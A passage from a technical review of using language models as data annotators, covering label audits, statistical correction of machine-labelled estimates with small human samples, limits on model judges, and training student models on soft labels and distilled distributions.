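where $A_R$ is the model's agreement with the human labels, $A_T$ is its agreement with the truth, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the human error rate. $J$ is the extra agreement that arises when the two tend to be right or wrong on the same items. Suppose the model and the reference labels are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, $J$ is 0 and they agree on $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 82\%$ of the items. If they make exactly the same errors, $J$ is 0.18 and they agree on everything, though both are still wrong 10% of the time. On the customer service messages, the models agreed more with the assistants who had only read the codebook than with those who had helped to write it, which suggests shared mistakes.

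### Errors in the human labels

When a model disagrees with a human label, the model is sometimes right. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, four models relabelled 160 items from each of four datasets, judging whether a text was consistent with its source. When their combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers labelled the item without seeing either answer, then discussed their differences. Their agreement (kappa) on these difficult items was 0.49 before the discussion and 0.85 after it.

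| Dataset | Models disagreed with the original label | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

When the models disagreed with the original labels, they were right 28% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third to first of nine models, so a team that trusted the original labels would have picked a worse model. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, dropped from second to eighth.

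The improvement in the models' scores is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers reviewed only the items on which the models disagreed with the label, so every correction changed a label to the models' combined answer. Where the models agreed with a wrong label, the error remained. In an audit, people should therefore relabel a random sample, including items on which everyone seems to agree.

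### Checking soft labels and rationales

Checking the calibration of soft labels takes more items than estimating one error rate. If a team sorts 400 audited labels into ten equal groups by probability, each group has 40. When 36 of the 40 are right, the group's true accuracy could be from 77% to 96%. Using three or four groups would make each estimate more reliable. If the soft labels represent vote shares, the team needs several independent votes per item, collected before the annotators discuss it.

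The team should also test whether the labels are stable, for example by rerunning a sample with a reworded prompt and checking how much the probabilities change. For longer projects, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of about 100 items, including borderline cases, and relabelling it when set conditions are met. A new model version or prompt change would be a sensible trigger. The paper also suggests that 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa when there are few categories. This seems optimistic, because with 50 items split evenly between two labels, changing one label moves kappa by about 0.04.

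When a company retires a model, the team using it for labelling has to show that a replacement works just as well. Cheng and colleagues compare how often the old and new models match the human labels, and treat them as equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. By this test, GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download and keep, could replace GPT-4o on most of their tasks. But the rule is too lenient for small samples, because they produce wide intervals, which usually include zero. It would be safer to require the whole interval to lie within a margin chosen beforehand, such as three percentage points.

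Auditors can check a rationale by breaking it into separate claims and looking for each one in the source. *MetaPersona* (2026) used a similar check on statements that a model had extracted from social science papers. Two people compared the statements with the full papers and settled their differences by discussion. They found full or partial support for 94% of the listed variables and 91% of the relationships between them, but only 86% of the more complicated statements about what explains or changes a relationship.

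Many rationales can contain an unsupported claim even when most individual claims are supported. If each claim has a 94% chance of being supported and the errors are independent, a rationale with five claims has only a 73% chance of being entirely supported. When a claim attributes a detail to two articles, auditors have to find it in both. This check would have caught the false claim that both Stockton reports mentioned a hospital. Auditors should also check whether the model left out a decisive fact, such as a different victim, because a rationale can be accurate in every detail and still support the wrong label.

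### Checking labels without human labels

Some projects have no reliable human labels to compare with. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes testing whether a model can reconstruct a text from its label. It works as follows:

1. The model labels a text. For example, it might call a passage from a bank's annual report "negative".
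2. The model writes 100 new passages of the same kind that are meant to be negative.
3. A program compares the encodings of the original and the new passages and averages their similarity.
4. The label fails if this average is below the lowest 5% of the averages expected for passages the model wrote itself.

The result counts only if the model also gives its own passages the intended label at least 90% of the time and the passages written for different labels are clearly distinct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met both conditions when it labelled five sample texts as positive, neutral or negative. When "mostly negative" was an option, it gave that label to only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative.

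The method caught at least one error. The model wrongly labelled the bank passage as discussing investments, and that label failed with a similarity of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.59. But some labels passed very narrowly. The correct "negative" label for the same passage scored 0.623 against a threshold of about 0.620.

Hansen also compared the method with human labels for sentences from financial news. On sentences where all annotators had agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed and 92% matched the human label. On sentences with less agreement, 68% passed and 65% matched. Hansen argues that some mismatches were human errors, because annotators had labelled sentences neutral that could well affect a share price. That is plausible, but similar pass and match rates don't show that the method finds the labels that are actually wrong.

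The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes both when it labels texts and when it writes them. Suppose the model swaps the meanings of "positive" and "negative". It labels a positive text "negative" and writes positive passages when asked for negative ones, so its labels and passages appear consistent. Hansen considers such cases highly unlikely. That is probably true of a complete reversal, but a model that misunderstands a term in the codebook could easily apply the same misunderstanding to both tasks. Only a comparison with the codebook's intended meaning would reveal the error.

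A model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it, in which case the method can't test those labels. The method would probably also work badly for coreference, because reports of different shootings can read almost alike, as the two Baltimore reports do. Passages written for "same event" and "different event" might then be too similar to tell apart.

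## Correcting statistics with a small human sample

Many projects label texts to estimate a statistic, such as the share of news sentences that express an opinion or how that share differs between newspapers. They can tolerate some wrong labels if the estimate is close to what full human labelling would have given and the confidence interval reflects the real uncertainty. If people label a random sample of the texts, the team can use those labels to correct the estimate as well as to measure the error rate.

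### How machine labels distort results

Labelling more texts doesn't remove systematic error. If a model labels 10,000 texts and answers "yes" for 32% of them, the usual 95% interval runs from 31.1% to 32.9%. If people would have said "yes" to 28%, the interval is narrow but doesn't contain the human figure. Comparisons between groups are also biased when the model makes more mistakes in one group than in another. A model that mistakes sarcasm for opinion will label more texts as opinion in a sarcastic newspaper than in a plain one, even if both express opinions equally often.

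In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one from human labels, at the usual 5% significance level.

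| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall, weighting both kinds of hypothesis equally | 31.2% | 50.3% |

Random labels would have had an overall error rate of 52.6%, so the smallest model was barely better. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimate of its size was off by 41% on average. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. Neither passing the alternative annotator test nor high agreement among the human annotators ensured correct conclusions.

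These rates partly reflect a strict definition of error, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. The models are also old, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens, too few for the models to reason before answering. Current models probably cause fewer wrong conclusions, but we can't tell from this study how many fewer.

The type of prompt seemed to matter little. Including examples or detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues' analysis explained. But the analysis explained only 15% of all the variation. It also counted accuracy separately, so a prompt that makes labels more accurate could still help.

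Trying many prompts and models and reporting only one is a greater risk. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, and for 68% of those with a real difference, at least one reversed it. High figures are to be expected with about 100 combinations per hypothesis, but even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

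Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found the same problem in finance and political economy, where the choice of model or prompt could change the size, direction and significance of an estimate. They conclude that researchers have to collect a human-labelled sample, and that machine labels can add to its value but can't replace it.

### Correcting a share

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining the two kinds of label. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the researcher adds the average gap between them to the model's result:

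$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - M_j)$$

$M$ is the model's label for a text, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $Y$ is the human label. The first sum covers the $N$ texts that only the model labels, and the second covers the $n$ texts in the human sample.

Suppose a model labels 32% of 10,000 texts "yes". People label 200 random texts from the same collection and choose "yes" four percentage points less often than the model does on those 200. The corrected share is $32 - 4 = 28\%$.

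The method works with any model because the average gap between human and model labels in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the gap in the whole collection. For example, a useless model might label every text "yes", giving a share of 100%. If people label 28% of the sample "yes", the gap is −72 points and the corrected share is 28%, the same as the estimate from the human sample alone.

A better model makes the estimate more precise. The variance is

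$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - M)}{n}$$

If the model and people disagree on 10% of the sample, the gap between their labels has a variance of $0.10 - 0.04^2$, or about 0.098. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00049, and the variance of the model's share adds only 0.00002. An estimate from human labels alone has a variance of $0.28 \times 0.72 / n$, so it would need about 390 labels to be as precise. With 200 human labels, the corrected interval is 28% plus or minus 4.4 points, compared with 6.2 points without the model. The corrected interval still just includes 32%, so the sample is too small to rule out that the model's share was right.

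With a poor model, this version can be worse than ignoring the model. If the two disagreed on 40% of the texts, the 200 human labels would be worth only about 100. The solution is to mix the corrected estimate with the ordinary human one:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat{\theta} + (1 - \lambda)\,\hat{\theta}_{\text{human}}$$

The researcher sets the weight $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. With 10% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.72, and the 200 human labels give about as much precision as 470 would alone. With 40% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.05, so the model's labels barely affect the estimate. The best weight never makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone. However, the researcher has to estimate this weight from the data, and the result can be somewhat off in small samples.

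The guarantee depends on how the team collects the human labels. If people label only texts that look interesting, the gap they find may not apply to the rest. As in an audit, they also need to label the texts before seeing the model's labels. If they accepted half of the model's mistakes, the measured gap would shrink from −4 to −2 points and the "corrected" share would be 30%. The method can't remove errors in the human labels, since it treats those labels as the truth.

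The same formula works for averages in coreference if whole documents are sampled. Suppose a model finds an average of 12 entities per article, and people who annotate 50 random articles from scratch find an average of 1.5 more per article than the model found in those same articles. The corrected average is 12 + 1.5 = 13.5.

### Correcting a regression

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regression, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's label with a corrected value:

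$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the team chose it for human labelling. The researcher then runs an ordinary regression on the corrected values.

Individual corrected values can look absurd. Suppose people label 2% of the texts, and one text has a prediction of 0.8 and a human label of 0. Its corrected value is 0.8 if it isn't in the sample and $0.8 + 50 \times (0 - 0.8) = -39.2$ if it is. The average over all the samples the team might have drawn is $0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times (-39.2) = 0$, which is the human label. Because individual values can be this large, the method needs a reasonable number of human labels.

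In a direct correction, $g_i$ is the model's label or probability. Egami and colleagues' method instead trains a small program to predict the human label from the model's label and other facts about the text. If a model labels texts from left-leaning newspapers as opinion too often, the program can learn to correct for this. The researcher divides the texts into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a program trained on the others, so that a text's own human label doesn't influence its prediction.

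### Probabilities or hard labels

Wang and Li tested whether these corrections work better with a model's stated probabilities than with its top label alone. They used the news sentences and hate speech comments described earlier, plus 4,271 news reports of events that people had classified as protests, rallies, demonstrations or marches. Their regressions compared left- and right-leaning news outlets with centrist ones, Twitter and YouTube with Reddit, and the types of protest event across years and regions.

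Every text already had a human label, so the researchers knew which slopes full human labelling would give. They then pretended to have only a small sample of those labels, repeated this with 2,000 random samples, and measured the typical error in the slopes. The samples had 100 sentences with five judgements each, 300 comments or 450 events. These are the errors in percentage points for two of the datasets, with probabilities before the slash and hard labels after it:

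| Data and model | No correction | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.62 / 4.86 | 5.78 / 5.99 | 4.81 / 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.16 / 5.51 | 4.84 / 5.67 | 4.66 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protest events, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 / 3.98 | 4.40 / 5.21 | 4.12 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
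| Protest events, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.38 / 5.34 | 4.09 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protest events, Qwen3-32B | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

Across the three datasets, probabilities gave lower error than hard labels in only five of nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine with either correction. Their error was 3% to 21% lower than that of hard labels with direct correction and 1% to 4% lower with learned correction.

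Direct correction was risky because it gives the model's labels full weight, which adds noise when the model often disagrees with people. On hate speech, it did worse than human labels alone with two of the three models, even with probabilities. With hard labels, it did worse in every row of the table. Learned correction with probabilities did better than human labels alone in all nine comparisons. Judging from the errors, the improvement was equivalent to having roughly 15% to 50% more human labels.

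Uncorrected labels often had the lowest error, because correction removes bias but adds noise from the small human sample. In one of Wang and Li's simulations, correcting with 50 labelled texts cut the largest bias from 10.2 to 0.4 points but raised the typical error from 7.0 to 11.4. With 250 labelled texts, the error fell to 5.0. Skipping the correction is still risky, because nobody can tell how large the bias is without human labels. For the news sentences, uncorrected probabilities from Qwen3-32B had an error of 16.8 points, compared with 11.3 after learned correction and 12.4 for human labels alone.

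With small samples, learned correction needs modestly fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy when it uses the model's probabilities instead of its hard labels. The saving was about 6% to 12% for the news sentences and 7% to 11% for the protest events. With GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, 500 human labels on the news sentences gave the same accuracy with probabilities as about 570 with hard labels. On hate speech, the saving was 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen3-32B and nothing for Luna. Luna gave its top label a probability of at least 0.95 on 88% of the comments, so its probabilities added little to its hard labels. Storing the probabilities costs almost nothing, so they are still worth keeping.

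### Choosing which texts people label

A team can also direct human effort towards texts where the model is likely to be wrong, as long as it records each text's chance of selection. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their version confidence-driven inference:

1. The model labels every text and states how confident it is in each label.
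2. People label a first batch, and a program learns how the model's errors vary with its confidence.
3. The team chooses further texts at random, with a higher probability where the program expects larger errors, and updates the program after every 50 to 100 labels or so.
4. The estimate weights each human correction by $1/\pi_i$, so a text with a 5% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one with a 50% chance.

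The estimate also includes the weight $\lambda$, so poor machine labels can't make it worse than leaving them out. For a share or an average, it is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\lambda M_i + (Y_i - \lambda M_i)\frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

where $N$ now counts all the texts. Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and 500 human labels. Their intervals were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and the last column shows how often intervals from machine labels alone did so.

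| Estimate | Extra human labels' worth, confidence-driven | Extra human labels' worth, plain correction | Machine-only intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
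| Share of right-leaning news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The method needed between about 250 and 750 human labels to match 1,000, a reduction of at least 25%. Its intervals contained the right answer at least 91% of the time. The plain correction chose texts uniformly and gave the model full weight, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing texts by confidence from the effect of adjusting $\lambda$.

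High agreement with human labels can be a misleading guide to whether a statistic is right. On the global warming task, GPT-4o's labels suggested that headlines with words like "proven" or "expert" were more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern, while the human labels showed the opposite. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people better on this task than on the other two, with a kappa of 0.57.

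### How well corrections work in practice

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning on four datasets, including product reviews and offensive German tweets. Four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied the AI labels. On average, both methods came closer to the regression results from full expert labelling than the small expert-labelled sample did alone, and design-based supervised learning usually did best.

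It was also less consistent. On a dataset about misinformation, it did worse than the other method and worse than expert labels alone, however many expert labels it had. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues couldn't find the cause, and agreement between the models and the experts didn't predict the poor performance. They suspect the weights may make the method unstable. They didn't test fewer than 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that number, so the 200 labels in the worked example are close to a practical minimum for regression.

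Baumann and colleagues were less favourable to correction. Mixing human labels with uncorrected machine labels produced false differences in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is expected of intervals that reflect the real uncertainty, since 100 human labels are often too few to establish a small difference. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

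This is hard to reconcile with the gains in the other studies. One likely reason for the difference is that no corpus had more than about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of each corpus and up to 70% of some. That left less room for the model's labels to improve the estimates. The study also counted how often conclusions about statistical significance were right or wrong, while the others measured how far estimates were from the target. Its results are a good reason to report the estimate from human labels alone alongside the corrected one.

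### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much machine labels can add to a random human sample. They considered the case where a model acts as a judge of another model's answers, which is also what happens when one model audits another's labels. People and the judge each mark an answer right or wrong, and the goal is to estimate the share that is right. However many answers the judge marks, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

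$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and machine marks. A correlation of 0.5 allows a factor of 1.33, and 0.9 allows 5.3. The limit holds for every unbiased method that samples uniformly and treats the judge as a black box, and the best choice of $\lambda$ comes close to it when there are many machine labels.

Dorner and colleagues then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. Agreement alone doesn't determine the gain. If 90% of a model's labels are right, three judges that each agree with people 90% of the time can be worth very different amounts:

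| Correct labels the judge accepts | Wrong labels the judge accepts | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 94.4% | 50% | 125 |
| 88.9% | 0% | 180 |

The limit can be higher than a factor of two. In the earlier example, people said "yes" to 28% of the texts, so always answering "no" would match them 72% of the time. The model matched them 90% of the time, so the condition doesn't hold and the limit is a factor of about 2.4. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could multiply the value of the human labels by up to four. Gligorić and colleagues' gain of 319% doesn't contradict the theorem, because they estimated a regression slope and didn't sample uniformly.

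On MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench (a comparison of chatbots' answers), the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks consistently improved the results. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model about five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for models of similar or greater ability.

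## Training a model on soft labels

Many projects collect labels to train their own model, often a small one that can label millions of texts cheaply. This student model can learn from one hard label per item or from a distribution over the possible labels.

### The loss for hard and soft targets

A classifier gives every label $k$ a probability $q_k$. Training lowers the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target $p$:

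$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

With a hard label, $p_k$ is 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, so the loss is $-\ln q_k$ for that label alone. With a soft label, every label with nonzero probability in the target adds to the loss.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, give a useful example. A boy laughs as he reaches for a balloon, and the question is whether it follows that "the boy plays with the balloon". The reference label is entailment. Of 1,000 crowd workers, 65.9% chose entailment, 31.6% neutral and 2.6% contradiction. Two students might score as follows:

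| Student's probabilities (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.17 |
| 0.66 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The confident student has a lower loss than the cautious one on the hard label, but a higher loss on the vote shares. The soft loss can't fall below 0.73, the entropy of the votes, and it reaches that minimum when the student's probabilities equal the vote shares. Any loss above the minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the vote shares and the student's probabilities.

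Training changes each label's score in proportion to $p_k - q_k$. For the cautious student, the hard label still leaves a gap of 0.34 on entailment, and training would keep raising the entailment probability until it reached 1. Training on the vote shares would hardly change the student's scores.

A team can get the same effect without a special loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, drew one vote at random for each item at the start of every pass through the data and trained on it as a hard label. On average, this gives the student the same gradient as training on the vote shares. On images with about 50 votes each, the student's loss against the votes was 0.505 with sampled votes, 0.510 with vote shares and 0.728 with majority labels. The average calibration error, measured on the top label, was 7.0 percentage points with majority labels and 1.9 with either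 of the other methods.

With only five votes per image, sampling did slightly better than vote shares (0.560 against 0.586). That difference comes from five runs and wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but sampling is easy to try.

### Distillation

In distillation, the target comes from another model, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues that compressed many models into one. They argued that much of what a teacher has learned is in its probabilities for the wrong labels, which the top label alone leaves out. For example, a model may assign a very low probability to a photo of a BMW showing a garbage truck, but a far lower one to it showing a carrot.

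These probabilities are often too small to affect the loss. In one example from Hinton and colleagues, the image shows a handwritten 2, and the teacher gives the label 3 a probability of one in a million and the label 7 only one in a billion. They therefore flatten the teacher's distribution with a temperature $T$, using the same formula as temperature scaling. At $T = 20$, and ignoring the other digits, the probabilities become 54% for 2, 27% for 3 and 19% for 7, so the student has to learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student trains at the same temperature and uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

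On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small one made 146. When trained on the large network's probabilities at $T = 20$, the small network made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then predicted 3 too rarely, but after the researchers corrected for this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. They chose the size of the correction using those test images.

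When correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add them in a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\bigl(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\bigr) + w\,H(y, q)$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and student's flattened distributions, and $y$ is the correct label. A fairly small $w$ usually worked best. The factor $T^2$ compensates for flattening, which shrinks the first term's gradient by about the same factor.

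Label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, doesn't have the same effect as training on soft labels. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's test, it gave a loss of 0.626, which was lower than with majority labels but much higher than with vote shares. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that when training language models, distillation helped most on tokens that are hard to predict, whereas label smoothing should help most on easy ones.

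Distillation doesn't necessarily save annotation work. Hinton and colleagues' teacher had learned from correct labels for the same digits. A language model can supply labels without such training, but its distribution may contain little to distil. If it writes out probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0, the zero stays zero at any temperature. Nath and colleagues' student avoided this problem because it imitated encodings of rationales instead.

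### Training on people's votes

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators have good reasons to disagree, their votes are the correct target and the majority label is a distortion of it. Their study, first posted in November 2025 and revised in July 2026, compares students trained on majority labels with students trained on vote shares. In the last two columns, the majority-label result comes first:

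| Dataset | Items | People per item | Accuracy | Divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ChaosNLI) | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |
| Ambiguous images (from CIFAR-10H) | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |

Training on vote shares brought the students closer to people on all three datasets and didn't significantly lower accuracy on any. Divergence fell by about 20% on average across the three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that figure covers only the images.

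The students' uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the student's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. The researchers trained only a small network on top of fixed encodings, which may be why accuracy is low. Wu and colleagues, who trained a whole language model on ChaosNLI votes, got much larger gains.

Training on soft labels may reduce accuracy on the most ambiguous items. In *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026), student models trained on soft labels matched experts' judgements of old manuscripts more closely than those trained on hard labels. But on pages in a transitional style, one soft-label student named the right script 19.6 percentage points less often than a hard-label student. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but a project that needs one label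 per item should check for such a loss.

All the soft labels in Singh and colleagues' study came from people, so it doesn't show that a machine's distributions work as well.

### Machine distributions as targets

A full comparison would train the same student on machine distributions, machine hard labels, human hard labels and human votes. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for coreference. *What's the Point?* used a language model to label coreference on a large scale, and the model's accuracy on three hand-annotated documents was 0.76, 0.93 and 0.85. Three documents are enough for a rough check of the labels but far too few to train a student on human labels for comparison.

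The closest evidence on language comes from *A Rose by Any Other Name*, whose researchers trained RoBERTa on different distributions for the same 341 inference items and tested it on other items with 100 votes each:

| Training target | Divergence from the votes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human votes per item | 0.060 | 0.653 |
| Five human votes per item | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4o's distribution, no human labels | 0.092 | 0.521 |
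| Llama 3's distribution, no human labels | 0.096 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3's distribution, guided by five human votes | 0.092 | 0.645 |

Students trained on machine distributions made without human labels matched people's votes about as closely as students trained on five votes per item, but they picked the wrong label much more often. When Llama 3 was also given the five votes and its own explanations for them, the student did almost as well as one trained on 100 votes. This is promising for projects that can collect a few votes per item, but the training set was tiny, the models are old, and the comparison did not include a student trained on machine hard labels.

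Some evidence suggests that machine labels are more useful when they express uncertainty. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) prompts a language model to list every label that might apply to an example, then trains a student model on the lists, which usually average fewer than two labels. On a question classification task, this method beat GPT-4o's single labels by 8.8% and the best competing method by 2.6%.

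Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, ran a more controlled test on ambiguous images of digits. An older image model had supplied the original labels, and about six people then labelled each image. These are the results for the best of three students, scored against the human labels:

| Training target | Accuracy where people agreed | Accuracy where people differed | Divergence where people differed |
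|---|---|---|---|
| Machine distribution | 77.7% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority label | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human vote shares | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Human hard labels were a better training target than machine soft labels, mainly because the machine's top label differed from the human one for about a third of the images, and a soft label can't make up for a wrong top label. However, the machine labels didn't come from a language model, and a current language model might match people better on text.

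*Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2025) appears to compare hard and soft labels on text, using news articles' stances on controversial topics. Training on human vote shares raised RoBERTa's F1 from 57.2 to 61.9. With machine labels, accuracy was 61.8% whether the labels were hard or soft, but recall averaged exactly 25% over four categories. A model that gave every article the same label would have the same average recall, so the result doesn't show which machine labels are better.

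### Twenty-five thousand machine labels

Machine labels cost so little that a project can collect many more of them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether having more labels makes up for lower quality. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments on German political parties' videos and distinguish it from criticism of immigration policy. People and models answered the same two questions: does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray immigrants negatively?

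Crowd workers gave one label to each of 3,800 training comments and three to six labels to each of 1,200 comments that the researchers kept for development and testing. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, labelled nearly 25,000 training comments. The researchers then trained four small language models ten times on each set. All the training labels were hard, so the study compares sources of labels and doesn't test soft targets. These are the average F1 scores:

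| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, 3,800 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2, 24,774 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, 3,800 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.5, 24,774 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Per label, GPT-5.2 was about as good a source as a single crowd worker. With the larger set, three of the four models did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels than on human labels. Trained annotators would be a harder standard, since the crowd workers' agreement with each other was low (Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.43 to 0.49).

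Majority labels in the test set might have hidden disagreement that favoured one side, so Hakimi and colleagues rescored the students against two statistical estimates of each label's probability. The Beta-Binomial model treats all annotators as equally reliable, while the Dawid-Skene model estimates how reliable each one is. GPT-5.2's larger set kept its lead on the same three student models, by 0.003 to 0.032 with Beta-Binomial and 0.024 to 0.057 with Dawid-Skene, but stayed behind on german-bert.

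Hakimi and colleagues put the cost at $28 for GPT-5.2's full set, $4 for 3,800 of its labels and $316 for the 3,800 human labels. The human figure is too high because it spreads the $416 total evenly across all the comments, even though the 1,200 test comments took several judgements each. If every judgement cost the same, the training labels cost about $194 and the test labels $222. A project that trains on machine labels still has to pay for human test labels, so its bill would fall from $416 to about $250, a saving of 40% rather than the 90% suggested by the training labels alone.

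The students also made somewhat different errors. Those trained on human labels wrongly flagged 2.1 comments for every hostile one they missed. The ratio was almost the same with GPT-5.2's labels, but it was 3.2 with Qwen3.5's. Both models labelled comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did.

Training on machine labels also made the student models more confident in their errors. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2–14% with human labels, 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5. A team that sends only low-confidence items to people would therefore miss a larger share of the errors if the student was trained on machine labels.

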